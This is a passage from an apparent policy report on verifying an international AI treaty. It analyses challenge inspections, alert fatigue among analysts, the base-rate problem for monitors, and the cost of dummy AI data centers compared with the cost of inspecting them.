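The list doesn't include the risk of being billed for an abusive request, so the cost rule probably has little to do with the lack of requests. Fear of an inspection that finds nothing matters more here, because decoys are meant to produce that result. An accuser that knew its target built decoys would have even more reason not to request an inspection.

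In April 2018, after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France did not use the procedure and instead bombed three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. They fired 76 missiles at one of them, the Barzah research center, where the OPCW's two previous inspections had found no violation. Syria had received more than five weeks' notice of the first of those inspections, partly because it had asked for a delay.

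Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead of bombing Syria. At least 12 Council members had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the strikes, enough to keep the Council from voting to stop the inspection. But Greengarden also thinks Syria might simply have refused to cooperate. If the three governments' intelligence was right, earlier inspections had missed something, and another might have too.

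The OPCW has investigated chemical weapons without a formal challenge, through special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. Governments were evidently willing to use inspectors when they did not have to make one.

Several diplomats tried to create a less hostile kind of inspection. In 1989 Britain proposed visits that would not imply any breach of the Convention, but developing countries resisted further inspections of their industry. In 2000 South Africa proposed a similar technical exercise, between a routine visit and a challenge inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency gained a similar power in 1997 through the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets its inspectors visit places to resolve questions about a country's nuclear declarations without first alleging a violation.

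European governments made military inspections less accusatory. Under a 1986 agreement that preceded the Vienna Document, a state could request an inspection if it doubted another state's compliance, but it had to give reasons. By 1994 states no longer had to give reasons, probably, in Asada's view, because requests had become routine. Governments then requested these inspections often enough to use up the quotas, while challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had no quota, remained unused. Inspections are easier to request when a request doesn't imply an accusation, both for honest governments and for allies of the suspected state.

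Staff and money limit inspections even when a treaty sets no quota. Tucker's workshop worked through a fictional challenge inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex, which needed 30 of the OPCW's 200 inspectors. Six such inspections at once would have occupied nearly all of them. The OPCW had no separate fund for challenge inspections, so in the scenario it had to cut back its routine visits to industry.

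Those limits are tighter now. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share. By May 2025, 51 member states had not designated a point of entry for inspectors and 20 had not given usable information about visas, which could delay an inspection even if the Council did not vote to block it.

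## Experiments and field studies of alert fatigue and flooded alarm systems

An AI inspectorate with too few staff would probably use software to search satellite images, electricity records and chip sales for thousands of sites and flag the suspicious ones. Analysts would then decide which flagged sites warranted a visit. Hospitals and computer-security teams have worked this way for decades, and researchers have measured how people cope when most alarms are false.

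### How few flags would be real

Much of the trouble is statistical and would arise even if analysts never got tired. Axelsson showed this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Break-ins are so rare compared with ordinary traffic that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness, even if it catches nearly all of them.

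Suppose a treaty monitor scans 10,000 sites, one of which hides a violation. It has a 90 percent chance of flagging the violation and a 1 percent chance of flagging each innocent site, so it raises about 100 false alarms. The share of flags that are real is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9 percent.

If the state stages 50 more suspicious sites and the monitor flags them all, the share falls to 0.9/150.9, or 0.6 percent. The change is small because the analysts already had a hundred false leads.

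A better monitor, with a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, raises only about one false alarm, so about 47 percent of its flags are real. Adding 50 staged sites cuts that share to 0.9/51.9, or 1.7 percent. The last column of the table assumes that inspectors can make 20 visits and choose at random among the flagged sites.

| False-positive rate | Staged sites | Flags | Share of flags that are real | Chance of finding the violation |
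|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | about 101 | 0.9% | 18% |
| 1% | 50 | about 151 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 0.01% | 0 | about 2 | 47% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 50 | about 52 | 1.7% | 35% |

Decoys hurt the precise monitor most, cutting its chance of success by 55 percentage points, compared with 6 for the other monitor. But even with 50 decoys, the precise monitor still gives inspectors almost three times the other's chance of finding the violation.

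A false-positive rate of 0.01 percent may be unachievable. The 137 American cryptocurrency mines that Koopmanschap and Barten mention would alone make up more than 1 percent of 10,000 sites, and a monitor designed to detect heavy, steady power use would flag many of them. Computer-security analysts call this kind of alarm a benign trigger, meaning that the software correctly detected the pattern it was designed to find, but the cause was harmless.

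### Why people miss rare targets

People who search through images miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by varying how often a target appeared in the pictures that volunteers searched. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

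Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect of rarity in a working clinic. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 clear ones to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session and missed 12 percent of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were obvious enough that all six found them in the second session. The radiologists knew the second session was an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference. But they had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought every patient was real.

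*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to say that no target was present, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not measurably change. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies, which may mean that studies with weaker results went unpublished.

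If treaty analysts behave the same way, they could catch some of the violations they would otherwise miss by moving along O'Neill's identification curve, but they would also raise more false alarms.

Feedback after every picture made people even more inclined to answer "nothing there," probably because it kept reminding them how rare targets were. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks start to count doubtful cases as targets instead. Treaty analysts would get their feedback from inspections, so a run of visits to decoys could teach them to dismiss suspicious sites. However, inspection results would arrive weeks apart, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from feedback that came only after a whole block of pictures. That finding rests on a single publication.

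Most of these experiments put a target in 2 to 5 percent of pictures, while the treaty example has one violation in 10,000 sites. Players of Airport Scanner, a game about searching luggage, faced rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

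Rarity matters less if the target is easy to see. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Analysts might therefore have little trouble spotting a large data center in open country but much more trouble spotting a small one disguised as a supermarket.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one remedy helped, which was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people missed fewer rare targets when the experimenters scattered known examples through the task, but the benefit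 depended on how often those examples matched the real target.

An inspectorate could add images of known AI data centers to its analysts' queue. Evans and colleagues suggest inserting known cases in hospitals too, to measure how much radiologists miss. Analysts who practiced on ordinary data centers might still miss a disguise that nobody had included. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 percent of trials. If mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets, shorter shifts might also help.

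### How people treat unreliable alarms

An analyst who receives a flag must decide whether to believe it. *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995) reports an experiment in which 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. The others responded to all of them or none.

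If the alarms look alike, people who match their responses to reliability in this way will miss real ones. Someone who answers a quarter of the alarms at random leaves three quarters of the real ones unanswered. With the precise treaty monitor and 50 staged sites, an analyst who matched responses to reliability would follow up only about one flag in 60.

The students had another job to do at the same time, while a treaty analyst's job would be to check the flags. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) is closer to the analyst's situation. Its 51 participants, recruited at an American university, played junior security analysts and judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities. They could consult a guide and had to decide which alarms to pass on to a senior analyst. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86 percent were false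 for the other.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Share of passed-on alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time per alarm (mean) | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The second group passed on far more false alarms in proportion to real ones, but its judgment was not necessarily worse. The averages imply that the first group passed on about 78 percent of real alarms and 28 percent of false ones. If its members had faced the second group's seven real alarms and 43 false ones, they would have passed on about five real alarms and 12 false ones. Of the alarms they passed on, 31 percent would have been real, close to the second group's 33 percent.

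The extra false alarms therefore took up time and created pointless work for the senior analyst, but did not clearly make people miss more attacks. The mean share of real alarms passed on fell from 78 to 69 percent, and the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss. The paper also cites Sawyer and Hancock's experiment on fraudulent emails, in which detection suffered only when 99 percent of messages were harmless. About the same percentage of flags would be false for analysts using the less precise treaty monitor.

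Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Of these warnings, 47 percent were false, but controllers at facilities with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers had often acted before the warning came because they were watching the same aircraft themselves. Treaty analysts with their own sources of information would also depend less on the software's flags.

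### Hospitals and security centers

Intensive-care monitors produce some of the heaviest alarm loads on record. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per adult patient per day, more than 80 percent of which need no action. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counts 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, with as many as 2,179 in one day. Of the total, 87 percent lasted 30 seconds or less.

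*Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* reports a survey of 92 nurses and nursing technicians in São Paulo in 2024. About 85 percent of the nurses and 69 percent of the technicians agreed that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response, and about 18 percent of each group had experienced alarm-related harm to a patient. These answers are opinions about a cause and are weaker evidence than measured response times.

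*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* compares 70 German nurses and finds no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If alarm fatigue simply built up with exposure, the nurses who worked more days should have reported more of it. But the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and nurses who tolerate alarms badly may cut their hours.

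Companies run security operations centers, where analysts watch for intrusions into company networks. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites more than 17,000 alerts a week at a typical large company. It reports that over half are false, with some estimates as high as 80 percent. Estimates vary partly because people disagree about whether benign triggers count as false.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, defines alert fatigue by how alerts are handled rather than how analysts feel. Its measures include the uninvestigated rate, which is the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, and the false-positive rate, which here means the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly label malicious. A center has alert fatigue when such measures exceed what it can tolerate.

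The share of flags that go uninvestigated is the more useful measure for a treaty, because it would show a backlog even if no analyst felt fatigued.

### Flooding a detector on purpose

Researchers have known since at least 2001 that an intruder can exploit false alarms. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) showed in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS* that outsiders could deliberately trigger false alarms in Snort, a widely used program that compares network traffic with descriptions of known attacks. They called this "squealing" and warned that other intrusion detectors had the same weakness. Tools that automated floods of false alarms appeared around the same time.

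A flood of false alerts can fill the detector's storage, make the detector drop alerts because they arrive too fast, or hide the real attack among so many false ones that the analyst can't find it. A treaty monitor could buy more storage and processing power fairly easily, so the third problem is the one that matters for AI inspections.

Analysts were struggling even without deliberate floods. *Before Applying New Technologies* (Heberlein, 2001) described overloaded staff and large numbers of false alarms at the US Pacific Command, and argued that much of the problem could be fixed with little or no new technology. *RADAMS* (2021) calls attacks on an analyst's attention "informational denial-of-service."

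Like the historical cases of deception, these papers are better evidence that floods are possible than that they are common.

Each false alarm on a computer network takes an attacker almost no effort, while each decoy data center needs a building. Staged signals such as anonymous tips are more like network alarms, because a state could invent a hundred tips in an afternoon. A treaty monitor that gave tips the same weight as satellite evidence would be much easier to flood than one that required physical signs.

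### Deciding which alerts to check

The simplest defense is to check the most serious alerts first, but a state can exploit this by staging serious alerts, just as it can exploit a policy of always visiting the most suspicious buildings. Suppose treaty analysts can examine ten flags a week. They normally receive six about unusual power use and 20 about unusual purchases, and they always check the power flags first. That leaves time for four purchase flags, picked at random, so a violation that shows up only as a purchase has a 20 percent chance of being examined. If the state stages four more power anomalies that week, the chance drops to zero.

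The analysts could instead check at most six power flags a week, chosen at random. The chance that a purchase flag is checked would then stay at 20 percent, but the chance that a violation is checked when it shows up as unusual power use would fall from 100 percent to 60 percent. Which rule is better depends on where a cheat is most likely to leave traces.

Computer scientists have modeled this choice as a game. In *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018), an auditor with a limited budget prioritizes alerts by type, and attackers then adapt to the policy or give up. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) criticizes several models of this kind. In the earliest, the defender had to choose a strict ranking before seeing how many alerts arrived. In a later one, the defender could cap spending on each type, as in the example. A third assumed that both sides knew the number of false alerts in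 advance, which the paper calls unrealistic because false alerts are unpredictable. Dresher's game has the same weakness if a state can stage events.

*SAC-AP* (2022) lets both sides respond as the backlog changes. The attacker chooses which attacks to launch, the defender chooses which alerts to investigate, and both can see how many alerts of each type are waiting. The method starts with a few strategies for each side and calculates the best way to choose among them at random. A learning program then searches for each side's best reply to the other's mixture and adds it to that side's list, and the process repeats.

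This is a cautious model for a treaty, since a foreign government would usually see the inspections but not the analysts' backlog. The model has no separate move for staging a false alarm. An inspectorate could add one by treating a staged signal as an attack that uses few resources and does no damage, but it would have to guess how many resources each signal takes.

### What AI triage could change

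Software can also investigate an alert before a person sees it. Some existing tools rank alerts by how unusual the activity is. According to *Cutting the Fuse*, these tools often fail against intruders who use a computer's own legitimate commands, because such activity looks statistically normal. They shorten the list of alerts without picking out the steps that matter most. A secret data center inside a working aluminum smelter would also be hard to rank, because its activity would look normal too.

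Newer projects use AI for more of the investigation. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes AI that gives a human analyst background information, while *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes AI agents that do the investigating. Nobody knows how well either approach would handle decoy data centers, because nobody has built a treaty monitor to test it with.

Suppose AI triage examines the 101 flags from the less precise monitor, keeps 95 percent of real violations and dismisses 95 percent of accidental false alarms. About six flags would remain, roughly 15 percent of them real. Inspectors could visit them all, so the number of visits would no longer limit detection, and their chance of finding the violation would rise from 18 percent to about 86 percent.

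The state designed the 50 staged sites to look real, so the AI might dismiss only a fifth of them. With the rest added, about 46 flags would remain, of which about 2 percent would be real, and 20 random visits would have a 37 percent chance of finding the violation. That is three times the chance without AI triage, but well below the 86 percent chance without the staged sites. Because good triage makes an imprecise monitor precise, it also makes decoys more damaging.

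AI triage could bring the uninvestigated rate close to zero, since software can make some decision on every flag. People would then have to check whether the dismissals were right. In the example without decoys, the AI dismisses about 95 flags, and the chance that the real violation is among them is 4.5 percent. On average, about one dismissed flag in 2,100 would be real, which is rarer than the items that Airport Scanner players missed 73 percent of the time. The people who check the flags the AI keeps would have a much easier job, because about one in seven of those flags would be a real violation.

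Decoys might also lead an inspectorate to ignore the real site. Security teams often respond to repeated false alarms by adding an exception to the detector's rules, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist. A state could build several warehouses with oversized chillers, wait for inspectors to find them empty and for the inspectorate to set its software to stop flagging that design, and then put its chips in the next one. An inspectorate could guard against this by giving exceptions an expiry date and inspecting a few exempt sites at random.

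Someone would still have to enter the flagged buildings, so if the first stage were faster, the main constraints would be the inspection quota and the need for governments to approve visits.

### From nurses to treaty analysts

Treaty analysts would have far fewer alarms than nurses or security staff. With 50 staged sites, the less precise monitor produces about 151 flags in a full scan. If it scanned once a year, ten analysts working 220 days each could spend about 15 analyst-days on each flag, compared with about 20 seconds for participants in the login experiment. Treaty analysts would therefore have little reason to become numb to alarms or to rush and guess. The CIA analysts who sorted refugee reports from Cuba in 1962 are a closer comparison than intensive-care nurses.

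The base-rate arithmetic applies regardless of workload, because having more time to check an alert doesn't change whether it is false. Analysts could use the time to look for evidence that is hard to fake, such as shipping records or the names of people who work at the site. But if a decoy matches the real site in everything they can observe from abroad, having fifteen days instead of one won't help them tell the two apart.

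The results on rare targets probably apply to anyone who scans raw images, and less to someone who studies one flagged site for weeks. The hospital studies apply least to treaty inspections, because hospital false alarms come from faults such as loose sensors rather than deliberate deception, and a nurse can walk to the bed and check.

People may lose trust in alarms after only a few false ones. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false warning that an emergency vehicle was approaching were slower to move over for a later, true one. Drivers who had received two false warnings did no measurably worse than those who had received one. If governments react the same way, the first empty building that inspectors visit may cause most of the loss of trust. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes an experiment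 in which drivers ignored warnings at both high and low reliability, and its review of earlier research finds mixed results on whether false alarms reduce compliance.

The average of 15 days per flag also applies only if the flags arrive evenly, and a state that stages them can choose when they arrive. If it staged 50 in the week before a secret training run, the same ten analysts would have one working day for each. A large hidden cluster would need about the same time to exceed the draft treaty's training limit.

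## The cost of a convincing dummy AI data center against the cost of inspecting it

A state would need 19 decoys to match a yearly quota of 20 inspections, and whether it could afford them depends on what each one costs. There is no published price for a dummy AI data center, but the cost can be estimated from the well-documented prices of real ones, since a dummy is a real data center without its most expensive parts. The cost of an inspection has to be estimated from inspections under other treaties.

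A site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment is convenient for comparison because it is ten times the size at which satellites reliably detect data centers, and all the telltale signs apply to it.

### What a real site costs

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group estimates the size and cost of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its model estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. A 100-megawatt site would therefore cost about $3.8 billion, including $2.6 billion for servers and networking.

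Estimates of what a data center costs to build vary widely. A 2026 guide by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield gives a range of $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt in the United States and Canada, excluding AI chips, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. Cushman & Wakefield's range for mainland China is $5.6 million to $8.6 million, according to TechNode Global. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* gives $14 million to $16 million for the most demanding builds.

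In the North American guide, power infrastructure makes up 21 percent of the cost, the building shell and sitework 17 percent, and land 7 percent. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an unsigned compilation of industry figures, lists air cooling at $1.5 million to $2 million per megawatt, liquid cooling at $3 million to $4 million per megawatt, and a bare shell at $80 to $160 per square foot.

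The size of the shell is harder to estimate. The Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates has a planned capacity of 100 megawatts and a footprint of 100,000 square meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10-megawatt AI facility fits into about 2,000 square meters. At that density, a 100-megawatt site would need only 20,000 square meters. The table uses the smaller area for the low case and the larger for the high case.

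| Part of a 100-megawatt site | How the estimate works | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building shell | 20,000 m² at $80 per square foot; 100,000 m² at $160 | $17 million | $172 million |
| Power equipment | 21% of the lowest Chinese and the highest North American construction cost | $118 million | $489 million |
| Cooling | $1.5 million or $4 million per megawatt | $150 million | $400 million |
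| Chips, servers and networking | $26 million per megawatt | $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion |

Applying a North American percentage to Chinese prices gives only a rough estimate. The table also leaves out land, which a government may already own, and the interior work that a decoy might not need.

### Four levels of decoy

A state could stage signals without constructing anything, or put up an empty building. It could then add a substation and cooling plant, and run real power through the site to produce heat.

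| Decoy | Cost | What would expose it from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Staged signals only | $0.1 million to $5 million | No construction at the reported place; supplier records that show no missing chips |
| Empty building | $17 million to $172 million | Satellite images without cooling equipment, generators or a substation |
| Building with substation and cooling plant | $285 million to $1.06 billion | Thermal images without heat; grid data without a load |
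| The same, drawing 100 megawatts | As above, plus $37 million to $73 million a year for electricity | Chip supply records; too few technicians and deliveries |

The figures for staged signals are assumptions, because nobody publishes prices for them. Hiring 20 trucks for ten nights at $500 per truck per night would cost $100,000. A shell company might spend $5 million on networking equipment, though the state could use or resell it afterward. A planted report could cost almost nothing.

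If a staged signal points to a specific site, a satellite image can show that nobody is building there. A rumor without a location is harder to disprove, and the best way to check it is to count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Supply records could therefore disprove a rumor of several million hidden chips but not one of 10,000.

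An empty building would probably fool a careful analyst only while it looked unfinished. Epoch AI identifies AI data centers by the combination of cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse. A high-resolution image costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars, so an analyst could expose a $17 million shell very cheaply.

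A standard Amazon data center, however, has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. A real data center also lacks visible equipment for much of its construction, so an empty shell could pass as a project that was behind schedule. Delays and exaggerated announcements are common in honest business, so analysts could not treat a mismatch between announcements and satellite images as a sign of deception. For example, the company behind the Ajman site announced in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

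Adding a substation and cooling plant would give the building the features analysts look for, but they would also look for signs that it was running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, cites parked cars and the colored streaks that moving fan blades leave in satellite images as evidence that buildings were operating. Water vapor above the cooling towers suggested that one building was still running nine months later. A dummy with idle equipment would produce no streaks or vapor.

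Heat is another sign of a working data center. The British thermal-imaging satellite company SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a bitcoin mine in Texas that showed heat from its cooling systems and substations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that data centers may also stand out because their temperature stays in a narrow range all day, whereas an idle dummy would warm and cool with the weather.

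Real data centers also stand idle before they open, so a cold building isn't proof of a dummy. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average to go from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation. A state could claim for months that its servers were late. After a year or two the excuse would become less believable, but by then a secret training run elsewhere might be over.

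A state that bought transformers and generators abroad would have to order them a year or two before it wanted the decoys, and the manufacturers would have a record of the sale. CRE Daily gives North American delivery times of 68 to 113 weeks for one common type of transformer and 60 to 100 weeks for generators. China makes much of its own electrical equipment and could keep sales records from foreigners.

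A state could also install hollow casings instead of working equipment. They would look much the same from above, and the state would not have to place orders for them with the usual suppliers. If the casings cost a tenth as much as the real equipment, which is only a guess, the low estimate for this level of decoy would fall from $285 million to about $44 million.

The most expensive decoy would draw real power and turn it into heat. Drawing 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, which costs about $53 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. Epoch AI's model of an American AI data center's yearly costs uses an industrial price of $83.40, which would raise the bill to $73 million. The model also assumes that data centers use 71 percent of their capacity on average. A dummy running at that level would need only 622,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $37 million at the lower price.

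Heaters would keep thermal images and grid data from exposing the site, but it would still contain no chips. If inspectors had good records of chip production and sales, they could ask which chips were supposed to be there. The site would also lack the frequent repair work of a real cluster. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians have to reseat cables, clean optical connectors and replace failed parts, so a real cluster has a steady flow of skilled workers and deliveries, while a hall of heaters needs a few electricians.

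The state could pay people to come and go as if they worked there. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) puts average labor costs at a 30-megawatt site between $2.5 million and $4.5 million a year, depending on the country, so a false workforce would cost little compared with the electricity. But every employee would know the site was fake, and any of them could reveal it.

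Even a screening visit would expose all four decoys. Spending more on a decoy makes it more likely to draw an inspection but does little to lengthen the inspection.

### What one inspection costs

The clearest figures on inspection costs come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW (2025), the organization's budget decision for 2026 and 2027, allocates €33.2 million of the €82.9 million budget for 2026 to verification and approves 210 inspections of the chemical industry. Dividing the verification budget by 210 gives about €158,000 per inspection, and dividing the whole budget gives about €395,000. Both figures overstate the cost of an ordinary inspection because the money also pays for other work, including verifying declared weapons and former weapons plants.

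An additional inspection costs much less than the average inspection. The 2027 budget adds 31 inspections and €963,000 for verification, or about €31,000 per extra inspection. This is a rough estimate because other expenses may also have changed, but it suggests that an organization with trained staff and a laboratory can add inspections cheaply.

Nuclear inspections cost a similar amount. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The agency spends roughly €150 million a year on this work, or about €50,000 per activity. Most of these are routine visits to declared sites, which would be simpler than searching a suspected one.

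At the high end of inspection costs, the organization preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty held a practice inspection in Jordan in 2014 that lasted about five weeks and cost around $10 million. A team visiting one data center would have far less ground to cover than a team searching for traces of an underground explosion, but an AI inspectorate would also have to hold exercises to stay ready.

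Pay would be the largest difference from nuclear and chemical inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who develop leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. At 220 working days a year, an engineer paid at that level costs about $2,300 to $13,600 a day.

The next table starts from the two OPCW averages, converted at an assumed $1.15 per euro, and adds the cost of AI specialists. The low case has five specialists who each spend ten days on an inspection, including preparation and the report. The high case has ten specialists who each spend 30 days. It also adds $500,000 per inspection by spreading the cost of one $10 million exercise a year over 20 inspections.

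| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary costs of an inspection | $0.18 million | $0.45 million |
| AI specialists | $0.11 million | $4.1 million |
| Share of a yearly exercise | none | $0.5 million |
| Total | about $0.3 million | about $5 million |

Twenty inspections a year would therefore cost between $6 million and $100 million, a range that includes UNSCOM's yearly budget of around $35 million. The $100 million figure is probably too high, since governments could lend specialists as they did to UNSCOM, and few inspectors would need to be among the best-paid engineers in the industry. But the calculation assumes that the specialists have other useful work between inspections. If an inspectorate employed ten of them full-time at $3 million a year each and carried out only two inspections a year, their pay alone would come to $15 million per inspection.

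### Comparing the two

The cost of a decoy divided by the cost of an inspection is the number of visits the decoy would have to draw before the inspectorate had spent as much as the state that built it. This ratio is lowest for the cheapest decoy and a $5 million inspection, and highest for the most expensive decoy and a $0.3 million inspection.

| Decoy | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
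| Staged signals only | 0.02 | 17 |
| Empty building | 3 | 570 |
| Building with substation and cooling plant | 57 | 3,500 |
| The same, with a year's electricity | 64 | 3,800 |

A dummy data center with working equipment would cost at least 57 times as much as inspecting it. One filled with hollow casings would cost about nine times as much. Staged signals are the only decoys that could cost less than the inspections they cause.

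Nineteen decoys would cost $0.3 billion to $3.3 billion as empty buildings, or $5.4 billion to $20 billion with substations and cooling. The real site they protect would cost $3.8 billion, so even at the low estimate, the equipped decoys would more than double the cost of the secret project. To cut the yearly chance of discovery to 10 percent, the state would need 199 decoys, which would cost at least $57 billion with equipment.

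A rich state could still afford 19 equipped decoys. They would cost between 1 and 4 percent of the $492 billion in data center projects that, according to CRE Daily, are already under construction in North America. Hiding the purpose of so many large projects would probably be harder than paying for them.

The comparison favors the inspector less at smaller sizes. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, large enough to exceed the draft treaty's training limit quickly, draws only about 10 megawatts. If costs fall in proportion to size, an empty shell for such a site would cost as little as $1.7 million, and a shell with working equipment about $29 million. Nineteen empty shells would cost $33 million, while 19 inspections at $5 million each would cost $95 million. Small sites usually cost more per megawatt than large ones, so the real gap would be narrower, but the state could still spend less on empty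 shells than the inspector spends on visiting them.

### Why wartime decoys are so much cheaper

Armies use decoys because a dummy can cost far less than the weapon that destroys it. During NATO's bombing campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, Serbian forces in Kosovo put out dummy tanks and guns made from materials such as wood, plastic sheeting and old truck wheels. That September, NATO's commander said aircraft had hit 93 tanks. *Newsweek* reported in May 2000 that a US Air Force team had found only 14 destroyed tanks. NATO disputed the lower figure. The difference doesn't measure how well the dummies worked, because pilots also missed real tanks and the Serbs could tow away damaged ones.

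The war in Ukraine offers better evidence on price. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2022 that, according to Ukrainian officials, wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. A Czech manufacturer of inflatable decoys has quoted prices of $10,000 to $100,000 each. If a cruise missile costs $1 million, a low estimate for the type Russia used, an inflatable decoy costs 1 to 10 percent as much. Russia uses the same method against Ukrainian air defenses. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that more than half of the drones Russia was sending were unarmed decoys.

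Much of this evidence comes from officials and manufacturers with reason to exaggerate. Still, both sides have kept using decoys for years, which suggests they work often enough to be worth the money.

Under an AI treaty, an equipped dummy data center costs at least 57 times as much as the inspection visit it draws, whereas an inflatable rocket launcher costs at most a tenth as much as the missile fired at it. Part of the difference is size, since a rocket launcher is a vehicle and a data center is an industrial plant.

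Treaty analysts have more time to spot a decoy than a pilot or drone operator, who may have minutes to decide whether a launcher is real before it drives away. Analysts can watch a building for years and compare images from different seasons. If they bought one image a week for three years, and each had an independent 2 percent chance of showing something wrong with a dummy, the probability that all 156 images looked right would be 0.98¹⁵⁶, or about 4 percent. The real figure would be higher because the chances aren't independent. A camera that cannot see a flaw in January probably won't see it in June, so analysts would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as a thermal image or a list of chip deliveries.

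A wartime decoy works once an enemy fires at it, even if the enemy realizes the mistake a minute later. A dummy data center works in a similar way when inspectors use up a visit on it. But the inspectors can then cross the building off their list, while a wooden launcher that survives an attack can be moved to another field and draw a second missile.

Staged signals are much closer to wartime decoys because they are cheap and quick to produce and need to look convincing only until someone decides to send a team.

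### Whether money favors the inspector

The claim that inspectors have the cost advantage holds up well for large buildings. If an inspectorate could add one visit for every new decoy, a state that built equipped 100-megawatt dummies would spend at least 57 times as much as the inspectorate. A fixed quota of 20 visits removes that advantage, because the inspectorate cannot pay for a twenty-first.

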